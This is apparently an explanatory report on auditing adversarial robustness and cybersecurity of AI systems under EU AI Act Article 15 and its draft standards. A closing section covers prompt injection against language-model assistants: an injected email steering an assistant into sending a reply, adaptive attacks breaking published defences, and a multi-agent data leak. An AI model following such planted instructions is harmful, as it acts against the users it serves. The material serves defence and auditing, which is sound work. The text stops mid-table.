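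### How the heading changes an audit

A technical report from ETSI lists the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as security testing techniques, while a TÜV AUSTRIA auditor could use the same attacks to assess robustness. The test may be the same under either heading, but the heading can affect who carries it out, what kind of attacker they assume and what happens when an attack succeeds.

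A machine-learning specialist would know how to check for gradient masking. A penetration tester would be more likely to examine how the scan reaches the model, and might find that a fraudster can replace the scan after the check. Neither is likely to find everything. ETSI recommends security testers with skills relevant to the AI system, and Owotogbe and colleagues want the audit to state how any missing expertise limits its conclusions.

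The assumed attacker can differ even within one scheme. Schweighofer and colleagues describe an attacker with a perturbation budget, often 8/255 for images, when they discuss robustness. For security, they want developers to rank attacks by feasibility and by the value of what they threaten. A fraudster has no reason to stay within that budget, and could crop or blur the payslip instead. The scheme might therefore lead a robustness auditor to measure resistance to an unrealistic attacker and a security auditor to describe a realistic one without measuring anything.

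If a successful attack counts as a defect, the developer has to improve the model or justify its weakness. If it counts as an incident, the operator examines the logs, limits the damage and restores the service. The bank needs both responses, because blocking the fraudster's account does not stop the next fraudster from using the same trick, and retraining the model does not recover a loan that the bank has already paid out. The distinction may also affect who bears the loss. If the provider had promised a minimum robust accuracy and missed it, the bank would have a much better claim than if the AIC4 report had disclosed the weakness as a remaining risk.

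### One heading or two

A combined heading works best when one organisation controls both the model and its safeguards, as a cloud provider often does. Query limits slow an attacker and adversarial training makes each attempt less likely to succeed, so it makes sense for one assessor to judge them together. A combined heading also reduces the risk that the reliability team and the security team each assume the other has tested for attacks.

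The drawback of combining security and robustness under one heading is that robustness also includes natural disturbances. A provider could fill the chapter with tests on blurred and badly lit scans, which give almost no evidence of how the system handles attacks. An auditor should therefore ask for separate results for natural disturbances and deliberate attacks.

Using two headings makes the model's own weakness harder to hide. If the bank confirms every income with the employer, very few forgeries will succeed even if the model accepts all of them. An audit that reported only the overall result would not reveal the model's weakness, and the bank might discover it only after dropping the employer check to save money. Separate headings also suit products whose safeguards need different expertise, such as a car with a camera and a lidar. The drawback is that there may be a gap between the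 two assessments, which ETSI's rule on unresolved threats could help to close if audit teams adopted it too.

For the payslip service, a combined heading is probably better for the provider's audit. The bank would still need its own assessment, because the provider's auditor cannot see the checks the bank has added. Both audits should use the same threat model, and someone should attack the service and the bank's checks together.

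## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its draft standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, and it lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Compliance will be mandatory, whereas TÜV AUSTRIA certification and audits under BSI's criteria are voluntary. The requirements do not apply yet, and most of the technical standards meant to define them in detail are unfinished.

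*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices and toys. Or it may pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in an area listed in Annex III, such as education or employment. A classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue images would normally belong to the first group, and a model that scores university applicants' essays to the second.

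Cars are a partial exception because the vehicle laws are in Section B of Annex I. The Act does not directly govern systems under Section B for most purposes, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended it. The laws in that section should eventually include matching requirements, so Article 15 will affect traffic-sign recognition only indirectly.

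### Robustness in paragraph 4, cybersecurity in paragraph 5

The European Commission's *Article 15* web page gives the full text. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

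Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws.

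The words "where appropriate" leave the provider some discretion. The maker of the kidney-cancer classifier could argue that nobody outside the laboratory can alter an image, so the system needs few defences against adversarial examples. An assessor would have to check that claim about access before accepting it. The maker of the essay scorer could not make the same argument, because every applicant supplies an input.

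Article 15 mentions redundancy only in paragraph 4, although redundancy can also help against attacks. A pathologist who examines every slide that the classifier marks as healthy may find a missed tumour whether a dirty lens or an attacker caused the error. Nothing in paragraph 5 stops a provider from counting the same safeguard under that paragraph too, but the provider would need to test it against attacks as well as faults.

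### The line between accident and attack

Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as dividing failures by cause, with unintentional causes falling under robustness in paragraph 4 and intentional ones under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. On this reading, paragraph 4 applies if a classifier makes errors because of the colours in images from a hospital's new scanner, and paragraph 5 applies if someone alters the pixel values to hide a tumour. The two paragraphs correspond roughly to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial and adversarial robustness.

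An assessor applying the Fraunhofer rule would assess adversarial training of the classifier under reliability, because the training strengthens the component, but on this reading of Article 15 it is evidence of cybersecurity, because it defends against an attacker.

Nolte and colleagues trace how EU documents moved resilience to attack from robustness to cybersecurity. In 2019, ethics guidelines from an expert group appointed by the Commission included it under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 white paper also treated it as a matter of robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act in 2021. Recital 27 of the final Act, which refers to the 2019 guidelines, still describes resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of technical robustness. Recitals explain a law and are not strictly binding, but courts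 often rely on them.

The division is also hard to reconcile with the EU Cybersecurity Act, which covers both deliberate and accidental threats. An accidental failure can therefore be a cybersecurity matter under the Cybersecurity Act but a robustness matter under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues warn that this could make it unclear which AI Act requirements a cybersecurity certificate covers.

Intent can also be hard to establish. A hospital that discovers a misread slide may not know whether someone altered the image or the file was damaged in transfer. Attackers may also be people who have permission to use the system. An applicant is allowed to submit an essay, but probably not to choose words purely because they raise the model's score. If a court read "unauthorised third parties" narrowly, the provider might still have to deal with such essays under paragraph 4, which mentions interaction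 with people. A provider would be wise to test for the failure before deciding which paragraph applies.

What the provider has to do also depends on whether a vulnerability is specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose testing this by imagining the model replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. The computed change to a tissue image would count as AI-specific under this test, but an unprotected connection between the scanner and the server would not. A photograph held up to a face-recognition camera is harder to classify, since software with hand-written rules might accept it too.

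Paragraphs 4 and 5 also differ on organisational measures, such as training staff or assigning someone to review alerts. Paragraph 4 requires them, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. This uncertainty matters less because organisations that use a high-risk system must take both technical and organisational measures to follow its instructions.

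### How much resistance is "appropriate"

Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget and lists no required attacks. Under other provisions of the Act, the right level of robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an acceptable residual risk may remain. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the law does not require complex models to resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to defences.

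They also find that the wording suggests a slightly lower standard for cybersecurity, since a system has to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They attribute this to providers having more control over faults than over the actions of outsiders. This is plausible for a software error, but less so for bad weather or a new scanner, which the provider doesn't control either. The lower standard might also give providers an incentive to describe ambiguous failures as attacks.

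The provider's choice of metric can make the same system look robust or fragile. In an invented example, the cancer classifier examines 1,000 slides, of which 100 show a tumour. It normally finds 90 of the tumours and recognises 880 of the 900 healthy slides, so its accuracy is 97%. An attacker then hides 60 of the tumours it would have found. Accuracy falls only to 91%, but the share of tumours found falls from 90% to 30%. Nolte and colleagues suggest future research on "robustness hacking", by analogy with the choice of favourable metrics in studies of fairness. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but lets them choose the metrics.

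Consistent performance is equally hard to define. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistency, but the Act does not specify how much variation is acceptable. A better attack can also lower the robust accuracy of an unchanged model. Since the requirement covers the whole lifecycle, the provider should probably repeat the tests as attacks improve.

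### When the component cannot be secured

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that providers have to meet the cybersecurity requirement for the complete system, not separately for each part. A system can therefore comply even when no defence makes its model secure enough, if other measures reduce the risk effectively. The paper analysed the proposed Act, not the final one.

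This resembles the second half of the Fraunhofer rule, under which the surrounding application has to handle what the component cannot. But the Joint Research Centre added that such measures may not always be possible, and that compliance may be infeasible for some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies. A provider that could not comply could not lawfully sell the system for a high-risk use.

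The two running examples suggest that the problem is most likely to arise when the provider cannot control how inputs reach the model, because outside measures are less useful then. A hospital can have the scanner digitally sign each image, so that the software rejects any file altered afterwards. The classifier may remain easy to fool, but an attacker would have to tamper with the tissue or the scanner. A signature on an essay, however, shows only who sent it, and the sender may be the attacker. The university could have a person read every essay, but then the model would save little work.

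Nolte and colleagues disagree with the Joint Research Centre about how to assess a system's components. Because paragraph 5 refers separately to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, they conclude that the provider has to assess each component individually and then combine the results. On the Joint Research Centre's reading, the hospital's supplier could rely on the signature without establishing how weak the classifier is.

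The component-by-component reading is safer for buyers, because a later customer might use the classifier without the signature. But combining separate results can also mislead, as in the earlier example of a monitor and a lidar that miss the same people. Nolte and colleagues mention interdependence between technical solutions as a difficulty. To satisfy both readings, an assessor would test the model alone and then attack the complete system.

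### Who assesses conformity

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment and receive the CE marking. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment. The European Parliament and Council state that biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that currently involve notified bodies, which are independent organisations that a member state has designated to assess products. The university's essay scorer could therefore reach the market without any outsider having tested it against attacks. This is a particular weakness for adversarial robustness, because developers have often overestimated their own defences.

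Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, follow the procedure in their own product law. The maker of the cancer classifier may therefore need a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers use a procedure based on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, they keep that option even when the product contains high-risk AI.

The 2026 amendment also allows notified bodies that already work under these product laws to assess high-risk AI systems, under certain conditions, until January 2028, 18 months after it entered into force. To continue after that, a body needs a designation under the AI Act, which requires it to show competence in the types of AI it will assess. An expert in medical devices may never have run an adaptive attack, so a provider should ask who will run them.

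A harmonised standard is a European standard prepared at the Commission's request. Once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that those methods meet the requirements. In practice, the amount of testing will depend heavily on the standard. Most providers will run an adaptive attack if the standard requires one, but many will test only a fixed set of altered images if that is enough to comply.

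### Whether other cybersecurity certificates cover adversarial inputs

A provider can also use two other EU laws to show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cybersecurity Act provides for voluntary certification of digital products and services, and under Article 42 of the AI Act a certified system is presumed to meet those requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act sets compulsory security requirements for products with digital elements, and a high-risk AI system that meets them also counts as meeting those of Article 15. The European Parliament and Council added this second rule to the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find, without changing its effect.

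Under both rules, the provider gets credit only "in so far as" the certificate or declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. A certificate for encrypted storage and secure updates would be good evidence that an outsider cannot replace the cancer classifier, but it would not be evidence of how the classifier responds to an altered image.

Neither route guarantees a test with adversarial inputs. Recital 77 of the AI Act comes closest, stating that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, including adversarial attacks, when the product is a high-risk AI system. But a provider can consider a risk in a document without measuring it. An auditor should therefore look for the threat model and attack results behind the declaration. If they are missing, the provider has to show separately that the system meets the part of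 paragraph 5 on adversarial examples.

Nothing in these rules counts towards compliance with paragraph 4. A certificate under the Cybersecurity Act may cover accidents as well as attacks, but under the AI Act it counts only towards the cybersecurity requirements. The provider must still show that the classifier works with a new scanner.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

*prEN 18282* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is the draft standard intended to support paragraph 5 of Article 15. They opened it for formal comment in May 2026, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) collected comments until 15 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, and the text may still change. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers similar threats, but prEN 18282 is based on the wording of Article 15.

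The draft takes the provider through the following steps:

1. Describe the system's purpose, its operating conditions and the assets that need protection.
2. Identify AI-specific vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them.
3. Determine which risks are relevant and which the provider can accept.
4. Select measures against each type of attack.
5. Test the measures.
6. Document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests.

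The draft's definitions resolve some of the uncertainty in the Act. They limit adversarial examples to small changes, but define model evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. A provider who tested only small pixel changes would therefore miss part of what the draft covers.

The definition of a model flaw is also broad. Nolte and colleagues had found the term vague because it could mean an ordinary programming error or any weakness that an attacker can exploit. CEN-CENELEC defines it to include weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and notes that these exist independently of external attacks. A classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes could therefore count as a model flaw, while the altered image that exploits it counts as an adversarial example. The provider might then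 have to address the same weakness in two chapters, which is inconvenient but makes the weakness less likely to be overlooked.

For each type of attack, the draft follows the five verbs of paragraph 5. It defines detection as identifying an actual or attempted attack, and control as limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time. Applied to the cancer classifier, the sequence could look like this (the examples are invented):

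| Goal | Possible measure | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Adversarial training | AI component |
| Prevent | Digital signature on each scanned image | Embedding |
| Detect | Comparison with a second model that uses a different magnification | Embedding |
| Respond | Withhold the result and alert a pathologist | Embedding |
| Resolve | Find the altered files, repeat the scans and retrain the classifier if necessary | Both |
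| Control | Let no patient leave the diagnostic process on the classifier's result alone | Embedding |

The sequence encourages a provider to plan for an attack that succeeds, which a robust accuracy figure alone does not. However, it groups measures by purpose rather than by where they operate. Adversarial training and a digital signature both count as prevention, so a provider could fill that heading with measures outside the model. An auditor who wants to know how weak the classifier itself is should ask for its results without the signature.

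The testing chapter has four headings on adversarial testing: general requirements, identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These are sensible subjects, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know would prevent some misleading results. The chapter also covers red-team testing, in which testers imitate attackers, and when in the lifecycle testing is necessary.

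According to the draft's contents list, the four headings on adversarial testing fit on two pages, together with parts of other topics. The acceptance criteria share one page with red-team testing and the start of the documentation rules, which leaves little room for pass marks that suit different products, attacks and budgets. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, but the provider will probably still have to choose and defend a numerical threshold.

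Two principles in the introduction also allow the provider to replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with an alternative justified in the technical documentation. Replacing randomised smoothing makes sense, for example, where it is too slow for the product. Leaving out an adaptive attack would be harder to justify, now that AI agents can attempt one with little effort.

The other principle is that the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Once the final version is in the Official Journal, a system could therefore have the presumption of conformity and still fail against a known type of attack. The presumption would show that the provider had followed an accepted process, but a buyer would need the test results to learn how well the system resists attack.

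The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity, which providers are expected to apply as well. This division is reasonable for specialists, but an attacker could combine a conventional attack with an adversarial one, for example by stealing a laboratory password and then uploading an altered image. Someone has to test that combination, and red-team testing would be the natural place to do it.

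### The robustness standard and the case for sector-specific tests

The standard for paragraph 4, prEN 18229-2, is further behind. It is Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework and covers both accuracy and robustness. Neither DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) nor the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), shows a split into separate standards. An early comment period closed on 6 January 2026, and DIN plans to publish the draft in January 2027, when the final cybersecurity standard is due.

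Keeping accuracy and robustness together is useful because developers often measure robustness as a drop in accuracy. But attacks and natural disturbances will be in separate standards with separate timetables. By contrast, the planned third part of the international ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness should cover both adversarial attacks and shifts in the data, according to *Lost in Vagueness*. A provider might therefore find the most useful attack methods in a robustness standard, even though the AI Act treats attacks as a cybersecurity matter.

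The same paper argues that general standards cannot specify suitable tests for every system. A robustness claim has to state what should stay stable, such as the share of tumours found, and which changes the system has to withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. The paper therefore calls for general standards for shared terms and principles, and more detailed ones for particular sectors.

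They illustrate the argument with two medical classifiers. One detects kidney cancer in tissue images, and its developers tested it with six attacks at three strengths each. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States. Both groups compared results before and after the change in images using the same measure, the probability that the model scores a diseased image above a healthy one. But testing a classifier against attacks would have provided little evidence about how it performs on images from another country, or the reverse.

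The comparison is a weaker argument for different requirements than it looks, because it only shows what two research groups chose to test. A hospital could reasonably want both tests for both classifiers, since someone could alter a chest X-ray and a tissue classifier could fail on another hospital's slides. A sector standard could do harm if it led providers to ignore attacks because natural variation was more familiar. The better argument for sector-specific tests is that they can set a pass mark. FIDO's face-verification test can do this because it specifies the attacks, the number of attempts and the task, which a standard for all high-risk systems cannot do.

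EU guidance is divided on whether standards should be general or sector-specific. The Commission's request to the standards bodies allows sector-specific specifications and encourages them where relevant. A Joint Research Centre report on harmonised standards, which *Lost in Vagueness* discusses, prefers a small number of general requirements and would add sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. Supporters of general standards reasonably worry about fragmentation, because a company that sells to several sectors would have to follow several documents. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that sector standards would stay consistent if they built on the general ones. It also proposes a shared repository of tests that could be updated faster than the standards, which would be especially useful for testing against attacks.

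An amendment now requires the Commission to request unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A unified standard for medical devices could include specific attacks on medical images, although the amendment does not require this.

### The new dates and systems already on the market

Article 15 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed both dates because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The main dates are now as follows:

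| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| January 2027 | Planned draft of the accuracy and robustness standard |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

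The amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The dates had not changed again by 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its timeline. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025) reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and the others were still in development. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The plan for the cybersecurity standard allows about eight months from draft to publication. If the robustness standard takes as long, it will appear around September 2027. Providers of systems in Annex III would then have about three months to apply it, and any delay could use up that time.

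Many systems will not have to meet Article 15 even then. A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, if the design does not change significantly. Orrick adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption is a particular problem for defending against adversarial attacks. A university admissions model that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain available for years without being tested against any attack. If its developer later retrained it to resist a new attack, and the change counted as significant, the system would lose its exemption and have to meet all the requirements. The developer would therefore have a financial reason not to fix a known weakness.

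## Language-model assistants: when the component cannot tell instructions from data

The draft European cybersecurity standard limits adversarial examples to small changes in an input. That definition fits an altered tissue image better than an attack on an office assistant that uses a language model, because someone who wants to mislead the assistant can send it a new message instead of slightly changing an existing one.

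A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how its input is likely to continue. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) explain in the Fraunhofer IAIS white paper *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* that the input contains both the task and the material for the task, with no explicit separation between them. If a user enters "Translate into English" followed by a German letter, the model has to infer from the meaning which words are the instruction. If the letter also contains an instruction, the model may follow that too.

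Prompt injection is an attack that exploits a language model's inability to tell instructions from data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls it direct if the user supplies the hostile instructions, and indirect if someone else puts them in an email, web page or document that the model processes during a task. Indirect injection is probably the greater concern for a buyer, because the victim is a user who has done nothing wrong.

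### From an email to a wrong action

In a hypothetical example, a singer asks an assistant to find the date of the next choir rehearsal in her email and add it to her calendar. The newest message gives the date, but someone has added an instruction for AI assistants to reply that the recipient will bring a cake.

1. The model requests the email tool. The software around the model fetches the message and adds its text to the model's input.
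2. The input now holds the developer's instructions, the singer's request and the email in one continuous sequence.
3. The model adds the rehearsal to the calendar. It then treats the sentence about the cake as part of its task and requests the tool that sends replies.
4. The software sends the reply, because the request has the right format and the assistant has permission to send email.

The singer now has to bake a cake. If the assistant could also access her bank account, the same steps could lead to a payment. As in an attack on an image classifier, all the ordinary software worked as written.

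### Why no perturbation budget fits

A perturbation budget limits how far an attacker may move an input from its original. An email written from scratch has no original to measure from, and messages of any length are normal.

The distance between two texts is also a poor guide to how much their meaning differs. Deleting "not" from "do not reply" reverses the instruction with a one-word change, while adding a 200-word legal notice to the end of a message leaves its instructions unchanged. An assessor could cap the number of words that an attacker may add, but real attackers would have no reason to stay within the cap. Randomised smoothing certifies a radius, which also requires a distance, so it offers no obvious guarantee here.

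The threat model should therefore set other limits by stating where the attacker can place text, what they know about the defence, how many attempts they get and which actions count as a success. Testers then report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted.

### Defences inside the component

Developers can word the prompt so that untrusted text stands out, or repeat the user's request after that text. They can train the model to rank instructions, so that a user's request outranks a sentence in an email. They can add a filter, usually a smaller model, that looks for hostile text before the main model processes it. Other defences run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

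*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues, re-tested twelve published defences of these kinds. Ten dealt with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited content from a model. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed. The attacks generated candidate texts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next candidates. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take.

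| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

With fixed attacks from a standard benchmark, attack success rates had been as low as 1% for the two prompt-wording defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Image defences had failed in the same way years earlier. The researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. An auditor who relies only on automated attacks could miss weaknesses that people would find.

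The rates in the table come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Some of the tests also assume a well-informed attacker. In the filter tests, the attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would rarely see.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Over six rounds, a language model uses the results to write new injections. On an assistant using GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against PIGuard was 0% for a fixed attack and 28.0% for this adaptive one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack's rate was only 4.6%. The choice of model can matter more than the defence, since the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence.

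These defences still have some value. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, found a measurable improvement from Meta-SecAlign models, which are trained to resist injected instructions. Filters can also stop crude attacks with little overhead.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

Developers now publish prompt-injection results for some of their models, and the figures depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The first row below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rows for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which drew on the model's February 2026 system card, the developer's own report on its tests.

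| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

A certificate for "Claude Opus 4.6" would mean little unless it specified the setting, because the model resisted every attempted attack in one setting and usually failed to in another.

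An auditor can't calculate the success rate of repeated attempts from the rate for a single one. If attempts were independent, a rate of 4.7% would grow to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was much lower, at 63%, probably because some scenarios are far harder to attack than others. The tester has to measure the rate at the number of attempts a real attacker could make, which may be very large for an assistant that processes every incoming email.

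OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 give average success rates over all attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against the Sol version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These rates are low compared with those in the adaptive re-tests, though the attacks differed.

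### Permissions and human confirmation

The surrounding software can limit the damage when a prompt injection works. If a choir's assistant has no permission to send email, for example, even a persuasive injected message can't make it promise someone a cake by email.

The tool Progent applies this principle by restricting the assistant to the actions that the user's request requires. In the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% without a defence. Across the models tested, the restrictions lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Restricting permissions does not help if the attacker can misuse an action that the task requires. For example, an assistant that has to answer the choirmaster needs to send email, and a hostile message could still change what it writes.

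A person can approve important actions before the software carries them out. The singer would probably notice a request to send "I'll bring a cake" and refuse it. The confirmation has to show the recipient and text taken directly from the request to the email tool, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary. Users who get frequent requests may approve them without reading. An auditor should therefore test confirmation with real users, and treat it as weak protection if they approve most of the hostile actions.

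### How CaMeL separates planning from untrusted text

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. For the singer's request, it would work as follows:

1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the choir's newest message, extracts the rehearsal date and creates a calendar entry.
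2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the message.
3. A second, "quarantined" model processes the message and returns the date. It has no access to tools, so it can't send a reply even if it follows the sentence about the cake.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action it checks a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone who has no right to see it.

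Peters-Gill and colleagues call the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the assistant can only follow a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Text in an email may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch. The singer's program contains no step that sends email, so no wording in the message can make the assistant send one.

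The guarantee doesn't weaken as attackers become more skilful, because neither model has to recognise the attack. It does depend on a correctly written interpreter and a trustworthy request. If the singer copied the whole message into her request, the planning model would receive the hostile sentence as a trusted instruction.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an assistant performs tasks with simulated tools, such as a bank account or a messaging service, while some of the data it retrieves contain injections. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence of the same name, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 629 attacks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the ordinary tasks (29.9%). SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59 (60.8%), though some attacks succeeded against Progent.

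The comparison comes from a competitor and has no result for an unprotected assistant. The AutoDojo tests do include that baseline, and an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5 assistant completed 70.2% of its tasks. PIGuard and another filter cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, and CaMeL cut it more than any other defence on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues still found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, so independent tests show both its security benefit and the loss of completed tasks.

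### What CaMeL does not prevent

An attacker can still supply false information. If the choir email gives the wrong date, CaMeL will put that date in the calendar, because a security policy can restrict where information goes but can't check whether it is true.

False information does more harm when the plan has many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie notice that the assistant must close. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the assistant clicks on it and opens the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering, because every step belongs to the approved plan.

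Policies offer less protection in this setting because a click at a point on the screen could close a notice or delete a file, whereas an action such as "send email" has a clear meaning. The researchers suggest comparing the screen with the web page's code, or asking a second model, and they built attacks to test both checks. They conclude that any such defence can only reduce the probability of an attack.

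The guarantee can also fail when several protected assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating assistant obtained job applicants' details from a database assistant and gave a summary to a third assistant to send to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database ended up in the summary. The third assistant treated the summary as part of its user's request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Each assistant had CaMeL protection and followed its own plan.

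On the researchers' benchmark for such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each assistant. An auditor who saw only the 0.2% could easily assume that the guarantee still held. They reduced the rate to zero by passing untrusted data between assistants through a separate channel that the planning models can't read.

### How the Fraunhofer catalogue carries over

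Mock and colleagues apply the AI Assessment Catalog's procedure to applications that use foundation models. The developer chooses the model only after defining the application, analysing its risks and setting measurable targets. Tests with data from the intended use come next, and monitoring continues after release.

They argue that nobody can prove a foundation model trustworthy in general, because it can perform an unlimited range of tasks. An auditor can assess the choir assistant with its mailbox and calendar, but can't assess the language model for every possible use. General benchmarks can help a developer choose a model, but they don't replace tests of the finished application.

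The original catalogue assigned adversarial attacks to reliability, but the white paper lists prompt injection under safety and security, where the measures mainly concern the application in which the model is embedded. For language models, the auditor would therefore begin with the second half of the Fraunhofer rule, containment by the surrounding application. The results of the adaptive re-tests support this order.

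The white paper lists access to external systems through plugins as a reliability risk, so one assessor could examine the hostile email and another the tool that sends the reply, without either following the attack from start to finish. An assessor should still measure how often attackers deceive the model, to learn how heavily the application depends on its other safeguards.

### Certifying a limit on the damage

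The evidence doesn't support certifying that hostile text will never deceive an assistant. An auditor could instead certify a limit on what a deceived model can do. For the choir assistant, the certificate might state that no incoming email can make it send a message, delete a file or create more than one calendar entry per request.

Ordinary software enforces these limits, so the auditor can inspect the code and test it without inventing a clever email. The auditor can replace the language model with a small program that requests every forbidden action, and check that the surrounding software refuses each one. With CaMeL, the auditor would replace only the quarantined model, because the planning model never receives the hostile text. The replacement should return the most harmful values it can, such as a false date or an attacker's address.

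The certificate would need to keep different claims apart:

| Claim about the choir assistant | Evidence | What could make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
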